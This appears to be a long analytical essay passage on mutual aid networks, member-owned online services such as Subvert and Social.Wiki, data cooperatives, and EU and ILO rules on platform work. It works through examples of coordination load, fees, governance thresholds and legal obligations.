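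Large groups divide the work. One team might answer the phone, another make deliveries and a third look after the money, each deciding its own routine. Questions that affect everyone go to a meeting of the whole group, and many groups decide them by consensus. Someone makes a proposal, and the others discuss and amend it until nobody wants to block it. Suppose the council offers a grant on condition that the group hands over the names of the people it helps. The money team may want to accept, but one member without immigration papers can block the proposal, whereas a majority vote could easily go against her.

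Spade recommends consensus for this reason, and gives the example of a centre for gay and transgender young people that made a decision without it. The adults who ran the centre agreed to help the police check visitors for arrest warrants. The adults stood to gain funding and job security, while the young people who could no longer safely visit had no say. But consensus takes time and only protects people who come to the meeting. Several of the British groups held separate meetings for coordinators and volunteers, and in one Scottish network the coordinators met every two weeks and passed news to the volunteers. This arrangement is efficient, but it looks more like an ordinary chain of command than the theory suggests.

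### A week with 60 requests

Suppose a network receives 60 requests in a week. Of these, 45 are errands anyone can do on foot, such as collecting a prescription, and 15 are lifts by car. The network has 25 volunteers, five of whom have cars. Each volunteer can take on three tasks, so the network can handle 75, which appears to be more than enough.

Two coordinators match requests to volunteers by hand. If each request takes 20 minutes to record, assign and check, 60 requests a week take 20 hours, or ten hours per coordinator. That is a lot of unpaid work, but they can do it.

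The first failures come from the order in which requests arrive. On Monday, drivers offer to run four errands on foot, and the coordinators gladly accept. By Friday the week looks like this:

| | Volunteers with cars | Volunteers without cars |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks they can take | 15 | 60 |
| Errands assigned | 4 | 41 |
| Lifts assigned | 11 | 0 |
| Capacity left | 0 | 19 |

Four people miss their appointments, although the network could still have taken on 19 more errands. Coordinators can easily fix this by marking the lifts in the spreadsheet and saving the drivers for them. It becomes harder when some people also need a Somali speaker, someone free on weekday mornings, or someone who can carry heavy bags upstairs. Matching software starts to look attractive when coordinators have to track several kinds of scarce volunteer at once.

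Posting every request in one chat group saves the coordinators time but takes up everyone else's. If each request draws four replies, every volunteer receives 300 messages a week, about 43 a day, to find two or three tasks. Hayden, whom Cocking and colleagues interviewed, saw something similar in a large organisation, where requests got lost and overwhelmed volunteers left. Departures make the problem worse. If five of the 25 volunteers leave, the network can handle exactly 60 tasks, so if one more falls ill, somebody goes without shopping.

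Coordinators have less matching to do when volunteers keep helping the same people. The LSE researchers heard that some volunteers supported the same person week after week, which may be one reason groups received fewer new requests as the first lockdown went on. If 30 of the 60 requests are weekly shops and each has a regular volunteer, the coordinators need to match only the other 30, which takes about ten hours. However, they may be slow to find out when a regular volunteer stops coming.

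### How far networks reach and how long they last

Mutual aid can spread quickly. Cocking and colleagues cite an estimate that people in Britain created more than 4,300 groups between March and May 2020, with about three million participants. For *#Caremongering* (2021), Seow, McMillan and colleagues searched Facebook for groups in 185 Canadian towns and cities and found 130, with 194,879 members by early May 2020. Nearly all had started within days of the World Health Organization declaring a pandemic. The researchers searched only for public, English-language groups, so they probably missed many others.

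Membership is a poor guide to how much help people received. The largest Canadian group, in Toronto, had 24,822 members and about 310 posts a day, or 1.25 for every 100 members. Amherstburg, a town of about 14,000 people, had a group with 2,622 members but 6.48 daily posts for every 100. Posts are also a rough measure, since they included jokes and news about shop closures. Total membership was still steady in September, but that may not mean people were still using the groups, since many never leave a Facebook group they no longer use.

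British organisers noticed volunteers leaving once the government told people to go back to work. Demand also fell as people became able to do their own shopping again, so a shrinking group had not necessarily failed. Charlie, a volunteer interviewed by Cocking and colleagues, said her group was archiving its records so that it could restart quickly.

In Minneapolis, donations fell while many residents still needed help. The city estimated that 76,000 residents, about a fifth of its population, urgently needed help with lost wages, food or rent. According to a website that lists mutual aid groups, crowdfunding campaigns and nonprofits, these had together raised close to $20 million. The federal operation ended in February 2026, and donations had collapsed by late April, according to NPR's *Some Minneapolis donors have moved on. The immigrants waiting for help haven't* (2026). One neighbourhood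 rent fund had helped more than 230 households and had taken in up to $10,000 on some days in February and March. Its co-founder told NPR that it had recently received about $8 overnight. Eviction filings in the city that April were 26% higher than a year earlier.

In April the same fund received $300,000 from two local foundations. The money covered rent for just over 60 households before it ran out. By then the project, which had relied on neighbours' gifts, depended on the kind of donor Spade warns about. Rent may be especially hard for mutual aid to cover, because a neighbour can collect a prescription without spending anything but can't pay someone else's rent for long.

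Organisers also wear out. Of the 32 whom Fernandes-Jesus and colleagues interviewed, 22 described an immense amount of work. One remembered working 12-hour days, seven days a week, for the first six or seven weeks, until she and a colleague each found a deputy. Organisers spoke of joy and pride too, and 26 saw benefits for the sense of community in their area. But the researchers recruited them months after the first lockdown, so the sample probably over-represents groups that had survived and people who had coped.

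A larger study, *Mental Health After Hurricane Helene* (Ryan, Sugg and Tyson, 2026), surveyed the mental health of 373 volunteers in North Carolina six to eight months after the 2024 storm. More than half had at least one sign of poor mental health, and 24.4% met the criteria for generalised anxiety disorder. However, 93% had been through the hurricane themselves, with power cuts, flooding or fear for their families, so the survey can't separate the strain of helping from the strain of the disaster. It also covered disaster volunteers in general, many of whom may never have joined a mutual aid network.

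### Who gets left out

Places where few people have time and money to spare may get less help from mutual aid. The Bennett Institute for Public Policy's *Social capital and the response to Covid-19* (2020) counted the groups that had registered on a national website by 27 March 2020. The number ranged from 0.04 to 2.3 per 10,000 people across local authorities, and areas with higher incomes and more graduates tended to have more. In a local authority with 250,000 people, those rates would mean one group and about 58 groups. The count leaves out groups that never registered and doesn't account for the size of each group. A later analysis of more than 4,000 online groups, *Explaining Observed Differences in the Location and Level of Engagement* (2022), also found that most were in areas that were better off and less affected by the pandemic.

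Defenders can reply that people in poorer areas help one another without forming groups that researchers can count. *Apart but not Alone?*, a survey in Bristol, partly supports this. Respondents in deprived areas were twice as likely as those elsewhere to report helping someone with money problems, but less likely to agree strongly that they and their neighbours were supporting each other well. Informal help may therefore narrow the gap but not close it.

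Outside money could help mutual aid groups. One organiser in the east of England told Fernandes-Jesus and colleagues that her group would have needed it if they had been based in a different area. But many funders give only to registered organisations, so the groups that most need grants may have to become more formal to get them.

Within a neighbourhood, who hears about help also depends on the choice of app. *Exploring mutual aid-based community engagement during the COVID-19 pandemic* describes one Chinese community where residents bought food together through the messaging app WeChat. The people left out were mainly older adults who struggled with digital tools and renters who didn't know anyone who could invite them. The British practice of putting leaflets through doors and taking phone calls was slower, but it reached people without smartphones.

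The lists that mutual aid networks rely on can also put people in danger. Immigration agents, for example, could use a spreadsheet of families in hiding to find them. *AMINA* (2026), a study of volunteers who send aid across borders amid political tension, reports that they keep shared records of recipients and expenses in groups on the messaging app Telegram. Software designed for charities offers similar functions, but only to registered organisations. The Star Tribune's *People find ways to help as ICE surge continues in Twin Cities* reports that networks in Minneapolis used the encrypted app Signal and kept members anonymous. Anonymity protects volunteers but makes new ones harder to vet. There is little evidence on how often such lists leak, but a single leak could lead to deportation for some of the people on them. Noah's group gave each volunteer one person's details at a time, which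 limits the damage if a volunteer loses their phone.

### Mutual aid and the state

Many people on the left, including Spade, worry that volunteers make it easier for governments to cut services. After Hurricane Harvey struck Texas in 2017, reporters celebrated volunteers who rescued people by boat and gave little coverage to the government's failures. Many American domestic violence shelters began as volunteer projects, then took government money that required them to work with the police, which made them less accessible to the women most at risk. Spade argues that groups should refuse money with such conditions and keep fighting for political change while they help. This may protect a group's independence, but it leaves the funding problem unsolved. The Minneapolis city government estimated the unmet need for rent assistance at nearly $16 million, while one of the larger volunteer funds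 there had paid out just over $1.5 million by May.

Another objection is that mutual aid doesn't scale. *Against Scale* (2020) argues that it was never meant to, since it depends on people who know one another and can respond to each person's situation. Britain's experience in 2020 partly supports this. More than 750,000 people signed up to a national scheme to help the health service, but by mid-April it had given them fewer than 20,000 tasks, according to a newspaper report included in *What have we learned about COVID-19 volunteering in the UK?*. Jules, a volunteer with clinical experience, told Cocking and colleagues that the scheme kept sending her to people who hadn't asked for help.

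Small groups can also cover a large area by working together. Fernandes-Jesus and colleagues interviewed organisers, 23 of whom said alliances with food banks, pharmacies, charities or other groups had made their work easier. One Scottish network held workshops with a local organisation so that each could refer people to the other. Such alliances spread help more widely, but they rely on institutions with premises and paid staff, which mutual aid groups rarely have.

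### City P

In South Korea, officials tried to build a digital platform on traditions of mutual aid. *Governance and Technological Challenge in Digital Solidarity Economies* (Seo and Ammari, 2025) examines the result in a medium-sized city it calls City P. Residents were to own a company that would offer shared bicycles, scooters, cars and parking spaces and return income to local people. A blockchain, a shared digital record that is hard to alter, would let everyone check the transactions.

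Government offices and outside technology firms kept control of the project. Many residents learned of it only after it had started. Some discovered that the city had painted a parking space outside their home and now charged them to use it. Older people couldn't work the app, and one woman said they ended up asking their grandchildren. The blockchain was intended to build trust, but it meant nothing to people who couldn't see what it did. Rumours spread about who was making money, several local organisers withdrew, and the service eventually stopped.

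Seo and Ammari argue that Hansmann's theory, which compares possible owners by cost, should also consider whether a form of ownership fits local custom. Korean villages had long organised shared farm work (*dure*), savings clubs whose members took turns to draw on a common fund (*gye*), and agreements to help one another (*hyangyak*). They believe people's trust in the platform depended partly on whether it resembled these institutions, and that a blockchain run by outsiders did not resemble them.

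The study draws on 11 interviews, internal documents and direct observation, and one of the researchers had earlier led the city council's inquiry into the dispute. That gave them unusually good access, but their evidence for the role of custom is weak. The residents they quote complain about parking charges, a confusing app and a firm whose competence they doubted, but none mentions the old institutions. People with no such traditions might have objected just as strongly. The old customs also differed from mutual aid as Spade describes it, since *hyangyak* obliged villagers to help.

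The evidence that residents lacked control is much stronger, and several of the changes Seo and Ammari recommend would be useful with or without the customs. They suggest starting with one neighbourhood or one service, publishing the accounts and the reasons for decisions, and letting older people book by telephone.

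## The case for online services owned by their members

Officials promised the residents of City P a platform of their own but kept control of it. Elsewhere, people have set up online services for themselves. Members of social.coop pay for and govern their own server on Mastodon, a social network of many separately run servers. A cooperative owns Transkribus, which uses AI to read handwritten documents. Subvert, a music shop that opened to the public in May 2026, belongs to its artists, record labels, customers and staff.

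Most members of these services are users, not drivers or couriers, and they argue about different rules. Members of a social network have to settle what people may post, which posts appear first, who can see their data and how to split the costs. Each usually has less at stake than someone who drives for a living. A customer who buys three albums a year loses little from a bad rule, so has little reason to study the bylaws. But someone who has spent years building an audience can lose it if the owner changes the ranking or closes the service.

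Hansmann's theory suggests that member ownership is worth the trouble where users are stuck with one supplier. The case is therefore stronger for a member-owned social network, where leaving means losing touch with people, than for a member-owned music shop, since musicians can sell the same album in several shops at once. Even so, musicians have produced one of the largest recent experiments in member ownership.

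### How Bandcamp's sale led to Subvert

Bandcamp is a website where musicians sell music directly to fans. Epic Games, a video game company, bought it in March 2022 and sold it 18 months later to Songtradr, a music-licensing company. Songtradr then laid off half the staff, according to Subvert's *Origin Story*, or 16%, according to Co-op News' *Subvert co-operative* (2026). According to both, the layoffs hit the staff union hard. Houghton (2026) reported in *New Bandcamp Layoffs* that the company had laid off more engineers that summer.

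Nobody asked the artists about either sale. Austin Robey, who had co-founded an earlier music cooperative called Ampled, proposed a successor that its users would own. Ampled had run short of money and closed in 2023 after three years, so he also had to find a better way to fund the new service.

Artists and labels join Subvert free, while supporters pay $100 once. Each member has one vote. Hypebot's *Free Bandcamp alternative Subvert launches with 22K members* (2026) reports 22,742 members at launch. Co-op News still put the figure at just over 22,000 at the end of July, so opening the shop to the public doesn't seem to have brought in many new members.

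### A cooperative and its corporation

Subvert consists of a cooperative registered in Colorado, which employs the staff and runs the shop, and a public benefit corporation registered in Delaware. A public benefit corporation is a company whose charter commits it to a public purpose as well as to profit. Subvert's has no employees. It owns the brand, the code and the trademarks, and it can sell non-voting shares to investors.

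Subvert's *The model* explains how its cooperative and corporation fit together. The cooperative holds all the corporation's founding shares, and the board that members elect runs both. The corporation permanently and exclusively licenses the brand and code back to the cooperative, and pays the cooperative each year to develop and run the platform. If the cooperative distributes profits to its members, the corporation receives a share, which goes to the investors.

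This is one way to raise capital without selling votes, a problem Stocksy and GrownBy also faced. Subvert's *FAQ* lists five investors who put in a total of $650,000, of which John Garry of Brooklyn supplied $600,000 through his fund. Under the terms in Subvert's *Changelog*, investors have a right to shares later, at a valuation of no more than $9 million. At that valuation, the $650,000 would become about 7% of the corporation. The cooperative would still hold all the votes, but no longer all the shares.

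Subvert promises that investors will get no board seats, but Garry can attend board meetings as a non-voting observer. Having supplied 92% of the investment, Garry can probably influence the board without a vote, especially if Subvert runs short of money and has to ask for more.

### Who decides what

According to Subvert's *Governance & decision making*, the staff handle daily operations, including product development. The board approves budgets, executive pay and significant policies. The members elect the directors and vote on changes to the bylaws and on any merger, closure or sale. The members' clearest gain from ownership is therefore that Subvert cannot be sold, as Epic sold Bandcamp, without their consent.

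Members have much less direct say over price, ranking, data and moderation. The board sets the fee and approves major policies, presumably including those on data. Staff would normally handle search and recommendations as part of product development, and a panel of members judges complaints about content.

Each class of member at Subvert elects its own directors. The planned board has nine seats, with three for artists and two each for labels, supporters and workers. The co-op reports having four worker members, who can elect two directors, while the far larger class of artists elects three. The first election, in June 2025, filled only three seats, and three founding directors stayed on.

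Members who want to change a rule can raise it in an online forum, where staff or directors may simply adopt the idea. A formal vote is harder to get. If all 22,000 members were eligible, the published thresholds would work out like this:

| Action | Requirement | Members needed |
|---|---|---|
| Hold a valid annual meeting | 0.5% of eligible members | 110 |
| Hold a valid special meeting | 1.5% | 330 |
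| Force a special meeting | 5% | 1,100 |
| Put a formal proposal to the annual meeting | 5%, plus a third of the directors | 1,100, plus 3 directors |

The real numbers will be lower, because members lose their vote if they haven't logged in for a year, and artists also lose it if they have no music on the site. But a member still needs ten times as many signatures to make a proposal as the cooperative needs people at the meeting that votes on it. The low quorum makes sense for a shop with thousands of occasional customers, since a higher one might leave it unable to decide anything. Together with the high signature requirement, though, it leaves most of the initiative with the board.

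Subvert also uses software to measure what each member contributes. It automatically records activity such as purchases and voluntary payments and converts it into "Ownership Points", which will determine each member's share of any future profit. As with X's scoring of posts, the result depends on the weight given to each kind of activity. X sets its own weights, but at Subvert a new group of twelve members, three drawn by lot from each class, chooses them every quarter.

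Drawing lots makes it difficult for a clique to take over. But with only four worker members, three of them would serve every quarter, while any given artist would rarely be picked. Subvert's management also defines which actions count within each category and can change them without a board vote. The points have no practical effect yet, because the cooperative expects to reinvest its profits for some time.

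### The price of a $10 album

Bandcamp takes 10% to 15% of most sales and waives its fee on about six days a year, while Subvert, a co-op-owned alternative, takes no cut. The FADER's *How Subvert is building a co-op owned Bandcamp alternative* (2025) reports that Subvert's board adopted this policy in 2025, and Subvert says that members had debated the proposal in the forum for months.

Instead of a fee, Subvert asks buyers for a contribution at checkout. The options are 10%, 15%, 20%, another amount or nothing, and the page selects 15% unless the buyer changes it. On a $10 album, before card charges, the difference from a 15% fee is:

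| | Buyer pays | Artist receives | Platform receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% fee | $10.00 | $8.50 | $1.50 |
| Subvert, default contribution | $11.50 | $10.00 | $1.50 |
| Subvert, buyer declines | $10.00 | $10.00 | $0.00 |

If buyers keep the default contribution, the platform earns the same amount as it would from a 15% fee, but the buyer pays it instead of the artist. If most decline to contribute, artists do very well until the platform runs out of money. If the service cost $400,000 a year and contributions averaged 8% of sales, it would need $5 million in sales to break even. Bandcamp's sales exceeded $250 million in the year before Subvert's launch, so Subvert would need only 2% of that, though it would be starting from zero.

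Subvert's *Funding & Economics* explains how money moves through the platform but doesn't give total sales, so there is little evidence of how close Subvert is to covering its costs. Subvert promised a public evaluation of the fee policy by May 2026, the month the shop opened to the public. By then, it would have had only a few months of sales to its own members on which to base the evaluation.

Companies can match the price. In August 2026 SoundCloud, a company-owned music site, began letting about 200 American artists sell downloads without commission, according to Music Business Worldwide's *SoundCloud starts letting artists sell downloads direct from their profiles* (2026). SoundCloud can end that offer at any time. Subvert's board can also bring back a fee, but it would have to answer to artists at the next election. How much that protects artists depends on how many of them vote.

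A small shop can also charge artists from the start. Ampwall, an artist-owned company with more than 1,000 bands and artists, takes 5% of each sale and $10 a year for every five hours of uploaded audio, according to Hypebot's *7 Digital Music Platforms That Put Artists Back in Charge* (2026). Artists keep slightly less of each sale, but the shop doesn't have to rely on buyers' generosity.

### What happens when someone flags an album

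Subvert bans AI-generated music. Under its *Bodies & roles*, if a listener flags an album they suspect of breaking this rule, the case goes to a moderation panel. The worker members choose the panel from the different classes of member. The artist has a right to be heard and can appeal the decision, although the description of the panel doesn't specify who hears the appeal.

The most serious penalty is expulsion. Subvert's bylaws require 30 days' notice and a statement of reasons, but they let the board expel a member for any cause it "in its discretion deems sufficient". Many companies reserve much the same power in their terms of service, but Subvert's artists can vote their directors out.

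Subvert wants the panel to protect the platform "without policing artists' creative processes", but a finished recording may not prove how someone made it. The panel might have to ask for early drafts or recording files, which many musicians would consider policing.

People make these decisions, whereas software makes most of TikTok's. Subvert's bylaws allow it to accept or reject new members by algorithm, but in practice members called curators review applications from artists and labels. They check that an applicant is a working musician or an active label, and they aren't supposed to consider taste or audience size.

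Human review takes a lot of time. If listeners flag 40 albums a month and three panel members each spend an hour on each one, the reviews take 120 hours, or about three-quarters of a full-time job. Ten times as many flags would require more than seven full-time jobs, and Subvert has four worker members. It pays its panel, curators and forum moderators, so more flags would cost it money. A volunteer-run server would need the same hours from people's spare time, and it could lose its moderators as mutual aid groups lose their coordinators.

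### Data cooperatives

A data cooperative pools information about its members, such as drivers' trips and pay. Members still own their records and let the cooperative use them. Under bylaws the members have agreed, the cooperative decides which outsiders may use the pooled data, for what purpose and at what price. It collects any licence fee, pays its costs and can divide the rest among members.

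Each member may earn little. If 1,000 drivers license their trip records to a city's transport department for $50,000 a year, and storage and staff cost $30,000, each driver gets $20 a year.

In 2018 the computer scientist Jaron Lanier and the economist Glen Weyl proposed organisations that would bargain over data on people's behalf, much as a union bargains over wages. But drivers can't withhold their trip records as strikers withhold their labour, because Uber already has the records. Uber could also compete with a drivers' organisation by selling similar records to its customers. Musicians may have a stronger position, at least where copyright lets them refuse to license their recordings.

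Members may benefit more from using their pooled data as evidence than from selling it. The British drivers who gave their records to Binns and colleagues learned things about Uber's cut that no driver could have worked out alone, and they did so without forming a cooperative.

*Worker Data Collectives as a means to Improve Accountability* (Hsieh, Nagaraj Rao and colleagues, 2024) mentions two American examples. FairFare helps workers find out how much commission a platform takes. Driver's Seat helps drivers and researchers investigate working conditions. It began as a cooperative and now belongs to a research project, the Workers' Algorithm Observatory. That move suggests the data was useful to researchers, but it is little evidence that drivers could make a living from licensing it.

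Hsieh and colleagues propose a workshop and report no results on whether members earned more or won better terms. They also leave open whose preferences should come first, how to protect workers' privacy while letting outsiders use the figures, and how to keep such a project going. The question of whose preferences come first could quickly divide a drivers' data cooperative, because full-time drivers might want to publish figures on low pay while others fear that the company could identify them from their trips.

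### Owning a service or being free to leave it

Another way to protect users is to let them take their data and contacts elsewhere, which gives the owner of a service a reason to treat them well. Open protocols, which are published technical rules that let separately owned services work together, can make this easier. Email, for example, lets people write to one another whichever company provides their account. Among social networks, Mastodon uses ActivityPub and Bluesky uses the AT Protocol. OpenCourier applies the idea to delivery platforms.

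The economist Albert Hirschman called these two forms of influence "exit", which a protocol strengthens, and "voice", which a cooperative strengthens. Subvert's members sometimes need both. The cooperative's bylaws let the board rewrite the agreement that every member accepts on joining, and a member who objects can avoid the new terms only by withdrawing within 30 days. Leaving is fairly easy for artists, many of whom can also sell on Bandcamp, as Hypebot advises, but supporters don't get their $100 back.

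In *Social.Wiki*, Henderson, Klokmose and colleagues (2026) argue that being able to leave a service isn't enough. Protocols may make owners more responsive, but the owners still control how each service works, and their leaders, incentives and investors can change. A user who leaves also gives up on the service instead of improving it. Cooperatives would let users improve it together, but they depend on each country's laws, and the lead author found from experience how hard it is to form one in the United States.

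Their own proposal is a web of sites that nobody owns. On Social.Wiki, every site has an "Edit" button, as an article on Wikipedia does, and anyone can change how the site looks and works. An AI chatbot can write the code for people who don't program. A change goes through these steps:

1. A visitor edits a site and publishes the result as a new version, stored on a server of the visitor's choice.
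2. When someone else opens the site, software on that person's computer collects the available versions and picks one to show.
3. By default it shows the latest version. If editors whom the person trusts have marked the site as protected, it shows the latest version by one of those editors.

On Social.Wiki, people choose which editors to trust and can replace the selection rule, so two users may see different versions of the same site. Posts and messages are kept in a shared store, so someone using one version can still read what people write on another. This lets people who disagree with a change keep the version they prefer and stay in touch with everyone else, whereas the side that loses a vote in a cooperative has to accept the result or leave.

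The system had at least 100 users when it was studied. A reading group and a film club kept using their sites, and the film club had a brief, good-humoured fight after someone anonymously scheduled *Twilight* as the next film. Henderson and colleagues had not yet seen a case that needed even the default protection, so it is unknown how well the system would work in a serious conflict.

They also built a ride-hailing site with no owner, a design meant to avoid the legal difficulties of cooperatives. The site suggests a fare by multiplying the expected journey time by a local living wage, and it takes no commission. It has arranged one ride, which the driver gave for free because the law licenses companies that own such platforms and it wasn't clear how the law would treat a platform without an owner.

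The system also can't run recommendation feeds that sift through vast amounts of data, because nearly all the computing happens on users' own devices. Many people never change default settings, so whoever writes them has a good deal of influence. Every Social.Wiki page loads a script from the team's web domain. Others can build rival browsers for the system, but for now that domain gives the team some of the central control it wants to abolish.

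A defender of protocols can point out that exit requires no meetings, signatures or quorum and protects people who keep losing votes. It can also be less drastic than Henderson and colleagues suggest. Bluesky lets users subscribe to different moderation services, so they can change what they see without leaving the network or persuading anyone else. Also, not all owners let their users down. Henderson and colleagues themselves cite Front Porch Forum in Vermont and Archive of Our Own as lasting successes.

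Users can jointly own a server that runs on an open protocol, as the members of social.coop do. They can then vote on the server's rules, and those who lose a vote can move to another server. *Let's fund the open social web*, written by a supporter of open networks, recommends community ownership as a safeguard against the political manipulation of platforms.

Both approaches still need people to pay for servers and staff. Mastodon uses an open protocol, but someone has to run each server. According to *Building with love, and paying for it*, millions of people use Mastodon, including journalists and communities at risk elsewhere, but it has very little money and institutional funders have largely passed it over.

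## The case for regulation, unions and public ownership instead

About 28 million people in the European Union worked through digital platforms in 2022, with 43 million forecast by 2025, according to Co-op News' *Implications of the new European Platform Work Directive for co-ops*. Tortorici's survey found 27 active platform cooperatives. The survey was not a census, but even ten times that many cooperatives, with 1,000 members each, would have 270,000 members, fewer than one for every hundred platform workers in the EU alone. Sceptics conclude that improving platform work soon requires changing the large companies through law, union pressure or public ownership.

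### Competition and self-exploitation

Some sceptics think cooperatives would struggle even if many more people founded them. In *Entrepreneurial Activism?* (2020), the media scholar Marisol Sandoval argues that platform cooperativism tries to change capitalism by starting businesses, which have to survive in a capitalist market. Competition can push cooperatives to behave like the companies they set out to replace, and can lead members to exploit themselves by working longer for less pay to keep the business running.

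The argument is much older than platforms. Rosa Luxemburg, the Polish-German socialist, wrote in *Reform or Revolution* (1900) that members of a producers' cooperative have to act as capitalist employers towards themselves. She expected such cooperatives to become ordinary businesses or dissolve unless they could secure steady customers shielded from competition.

Suppose a delivery cooperative employs its riders at €12 an hour, and social contributions add €3. At two deliveries an hour, labour costs €7.50 per delivery. A rival treats its riders as self-employed, pays them €4.50 per delivery and owes no contributions. The cooperative can charge €3 more and lose customers, or its members can vote to match the rival's labour cost, which would cut their wage from €12 to €7.20 an hour.

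The argument is strongest where the service is cheap, suppliers differ little and labour is the main cost. It is weaker for a cooperative such as Stocksy, whose clients pay for a particular style and for legal clearance. The argument also depends on how the rival keeps its costs down. In the example, the whole €3 gap exists because the rival treats its riders as self-employed, so a law that made both businesses employ their riders on the same terms would close it.

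### What the Platform Work Directive requires

The main European law of this kind is the Platform Work Directive, formally *Directive (EU) 2024/2831 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024). It covers services provided at least partly online that organise paid work by individuals at a customer's request and use automated systems to monitor the workers or make decisions about them.

Its best-known rule is the presumption of employment. If the facts show that a platform directs and controls someone's work, the law presumes that the person is an employee, and the platform must prove otherwise. A courier might point to fixed prices, constant tracking and penalties for refusing jobs as evidence of control. The presumption doesn't reclassify anyone automatically, and it doesn't apply in tax or social security cases unless a country chooses to extend it.

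Each country also writes its own version of the rules in the EU's Platform Work Directive. Wolters Kluwer's *Implementing the Presumption of Employment of the Platform Work Directive* criticises the common standards as vague and notes that an earlier proposal would have presumed every platform worker to be an employee. European transport unions, in ETF's *Platform Directive*, called the final text a step forward but much weaker than they had wanted, and blamed national governments, especially France's.

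The European Commission estimates that about one in five platform workers is wrongly classified as self-employed. On that estimate, the presumption of employment would not change most platform workers' status. Most of the rules on software and personal data also cover people who really are self-employed, so they affect more workers.

These rules bar platforms from using automated systems to process data on a worker's emotional state or private conversations, or to collect data while the worker is neither working nor offering to work. Platforms can't use personal data to predict whether someone will join a strike, or to infer union membership, health or migration status. They can still check a driver's selfie against that driver's own photo, as Uber does, but can't identify a driver by searching a database of faces.

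Platforms must also tell workers the main factors the software uses and how much each counts. The driver who turned down two jobs and wondered whether Uber's system was ignoring him worked in Britain, outside the EU. If the directive covered him, he could ask whether refusals affect later offers and by how much.

Suppose software flags a courier in Milan for fraud. The directive sets out what should happen next:

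1. A person, not the software, decides whether to suspend the account.
2. The platform gives the courier written reasons, at the latest on the day the suspension takes effect.
3. The courier can discuss the facts with a named contact who has the authority to explain the decision.
4. If the courier asks for a review, the platform must answer in writing within two weeks.
5. If the suspension violated the courier's rights, the platform must reverse it or, where that is impossible, pay compensation.

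This is far more than the Indian workers had when chatbots failed to resolve their disputes about pay. But the human decision in the first step may be hurried. An employee who had to judge 200 flagged accounts in an eight-hour day would have less than two and a half minutes for each. The directive requires platforms to provide enough trained staff with the power to overrule the software, and protects those staff from dismissal for using that power, but it doesn't set a minimum number of reviewers or a minimum time per case. The right to a review excludes workers who count as "business users" under a separate EU regulation on online marketplaces, which has its own procedures.

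A larger limit is that the directive governs how platforms use software but lets them choose the software's goals. Uber could disclose every factor in its dynamic pricing and still take half of some fares.

### Which countries met the deadline

EU governments had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia did so in time, according to a count by the news site EUobserver cited in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026). Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had met some of its requirements, and Malta and Cyprus already had laws that give platform workers employment status. Unions fear that some of the remaining countries will weaken their existing labour laws, according to EUobserver's own report, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery*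 (Stawiska, 2026).

A day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli (2026), in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, counted only three countries, leaving out Lithuania. They also found that eight, including Germany and Denmark, hadn't published a draft. Until a country transposes a directive, workers there generally can't enforce it against a private company. On the day of the deadline, the European Commission urged governments to act "swiftly, fully and effectively", according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026). The EU's Court of Justice can fine governments that don't. In 2025 it fined Germany €34 million for transposing a directive on whistleblowers late.

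Courts and regulators have already used older laws against platforms. In 2020 a court in Bologna ruled that Deliveroo's software unlawfully penalised couriers who missed shifts, even when they were ill or on strike. Spain's Supreme Court ruled that year that couriers for the delivery app Glovo were employees, and authorities are now seeking about €450 million from the company. In August 2026 Dutch regulators fined Uber €825 million for dismissing drivers through automated systems. Simet and Bacciarelli welcome these cases but object that workers shouldn't have to win their rights one lawsuit at a time. Still, the cases support the sceptics' argument about reach, since a single ruling can affect more workers than most cooperatives will ever have as members.

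### The new international convention

On 12 June 2026, after two years of negotiations, the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency that sets labour standards, adopted the first global treaty on platform work. According to Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026), the vote was 406 to 8, with 36 abstentions. The United States and New Zealand voted against the treaty, and the United Kingdom abstained. Negotiators ran out of time to finish a non-binding recommendation that would have explained how to apply the treaty.

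The ILO's *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (2026), known as Convention No. 193, reaches beyond Europe but asks less of platforms:

| | EU directive | ILO convention |
|---|---|---|
| Employment status | Presumed where facts show direction and control | States must ensure correct classification, guided mainly by the facts |
| Information about software | Main factors and their relative importance | That automated systems are in use, and how far they affect conditions and access to work |
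| Deactivation | A person must decide | No discriminatory or unlawful grounds; review on request, with "appropriate human involvement" |
| Time allowed for a review | Two weeks | "Without unreasonable delay" |
| Minimum pay | Depends on employee status and national law | Any applicable minimum wage for employees; states must consider extending it to others |

The convention binds only countries that ratify it, and it comes into force a year after the second ratification, so it can't bind any country before June 2027.

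In *The ILO Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention, 2026 (No. 193)*, De Stefano (2026) considers the Convention's coverage of self-employed workers a major advance. A country can adapt some protections for self-employed people, such as those on safety at work, but can't deny them these protections altogether. De Stefano, a law professor, advised the workers' side during the negotiations, and national courts may read some of the compromise wording less generously than De Stefano does.

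### Whether the rules bind cooperatives

Both laws define a platform by what it does, and neither exempts cooperatives. A drivers' cooperative in the EU that dispatches trips automatically would therefore have to explain its software to its drivers and have a person decide every suspension. The convention lets a government exclude "limited categories" of platforms where special problems arise. A government could try to exclude small cooperatives this way, but it would first have to consult employers and workers and then report its reasons to the ILO.

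Both laws cover only paid work, so they don't apply to most mutual aid, and the directive's preamble expressly excludes organisations that coordinate volunteers. The laws also don't apply to a member-owned social network, because it doesn't organise paid work for its users.

The directive could give cooperative members information that ownership alone doesn't. Its duties apply even when an outside firm runs the software. A cooperative that rents its dispatch system would have to tell drivers which factors the system uses, so it would need a supplier willing to disclose them.

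The presumption of employment is harder to apply. It makes little difference to a cooperative that already employs its riders. *Digital platform work benefits platform cooperativism* (2024) notes that worker-members often have employee status, but that self-employed members fall outside health and safety law in most countries. If a self-employed member claimed to be an employee, the cooperative could answer that its drivers set their own rules. But a driver who lost the vote on dispatch still has to follow instructions from the software that the majority chose. National courts will probably have to decide how much weight to give a member's vote when software controls the daily work.

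Compliance also costs money. The Spanish federation of worker cooperatives thinks the directive suits small cooperatives overall, but worries that badly written national laws could create needless costs for them. A federation such as CoopCycle could reduce the cost by preparing one explanation of its shared software that all its members could use.

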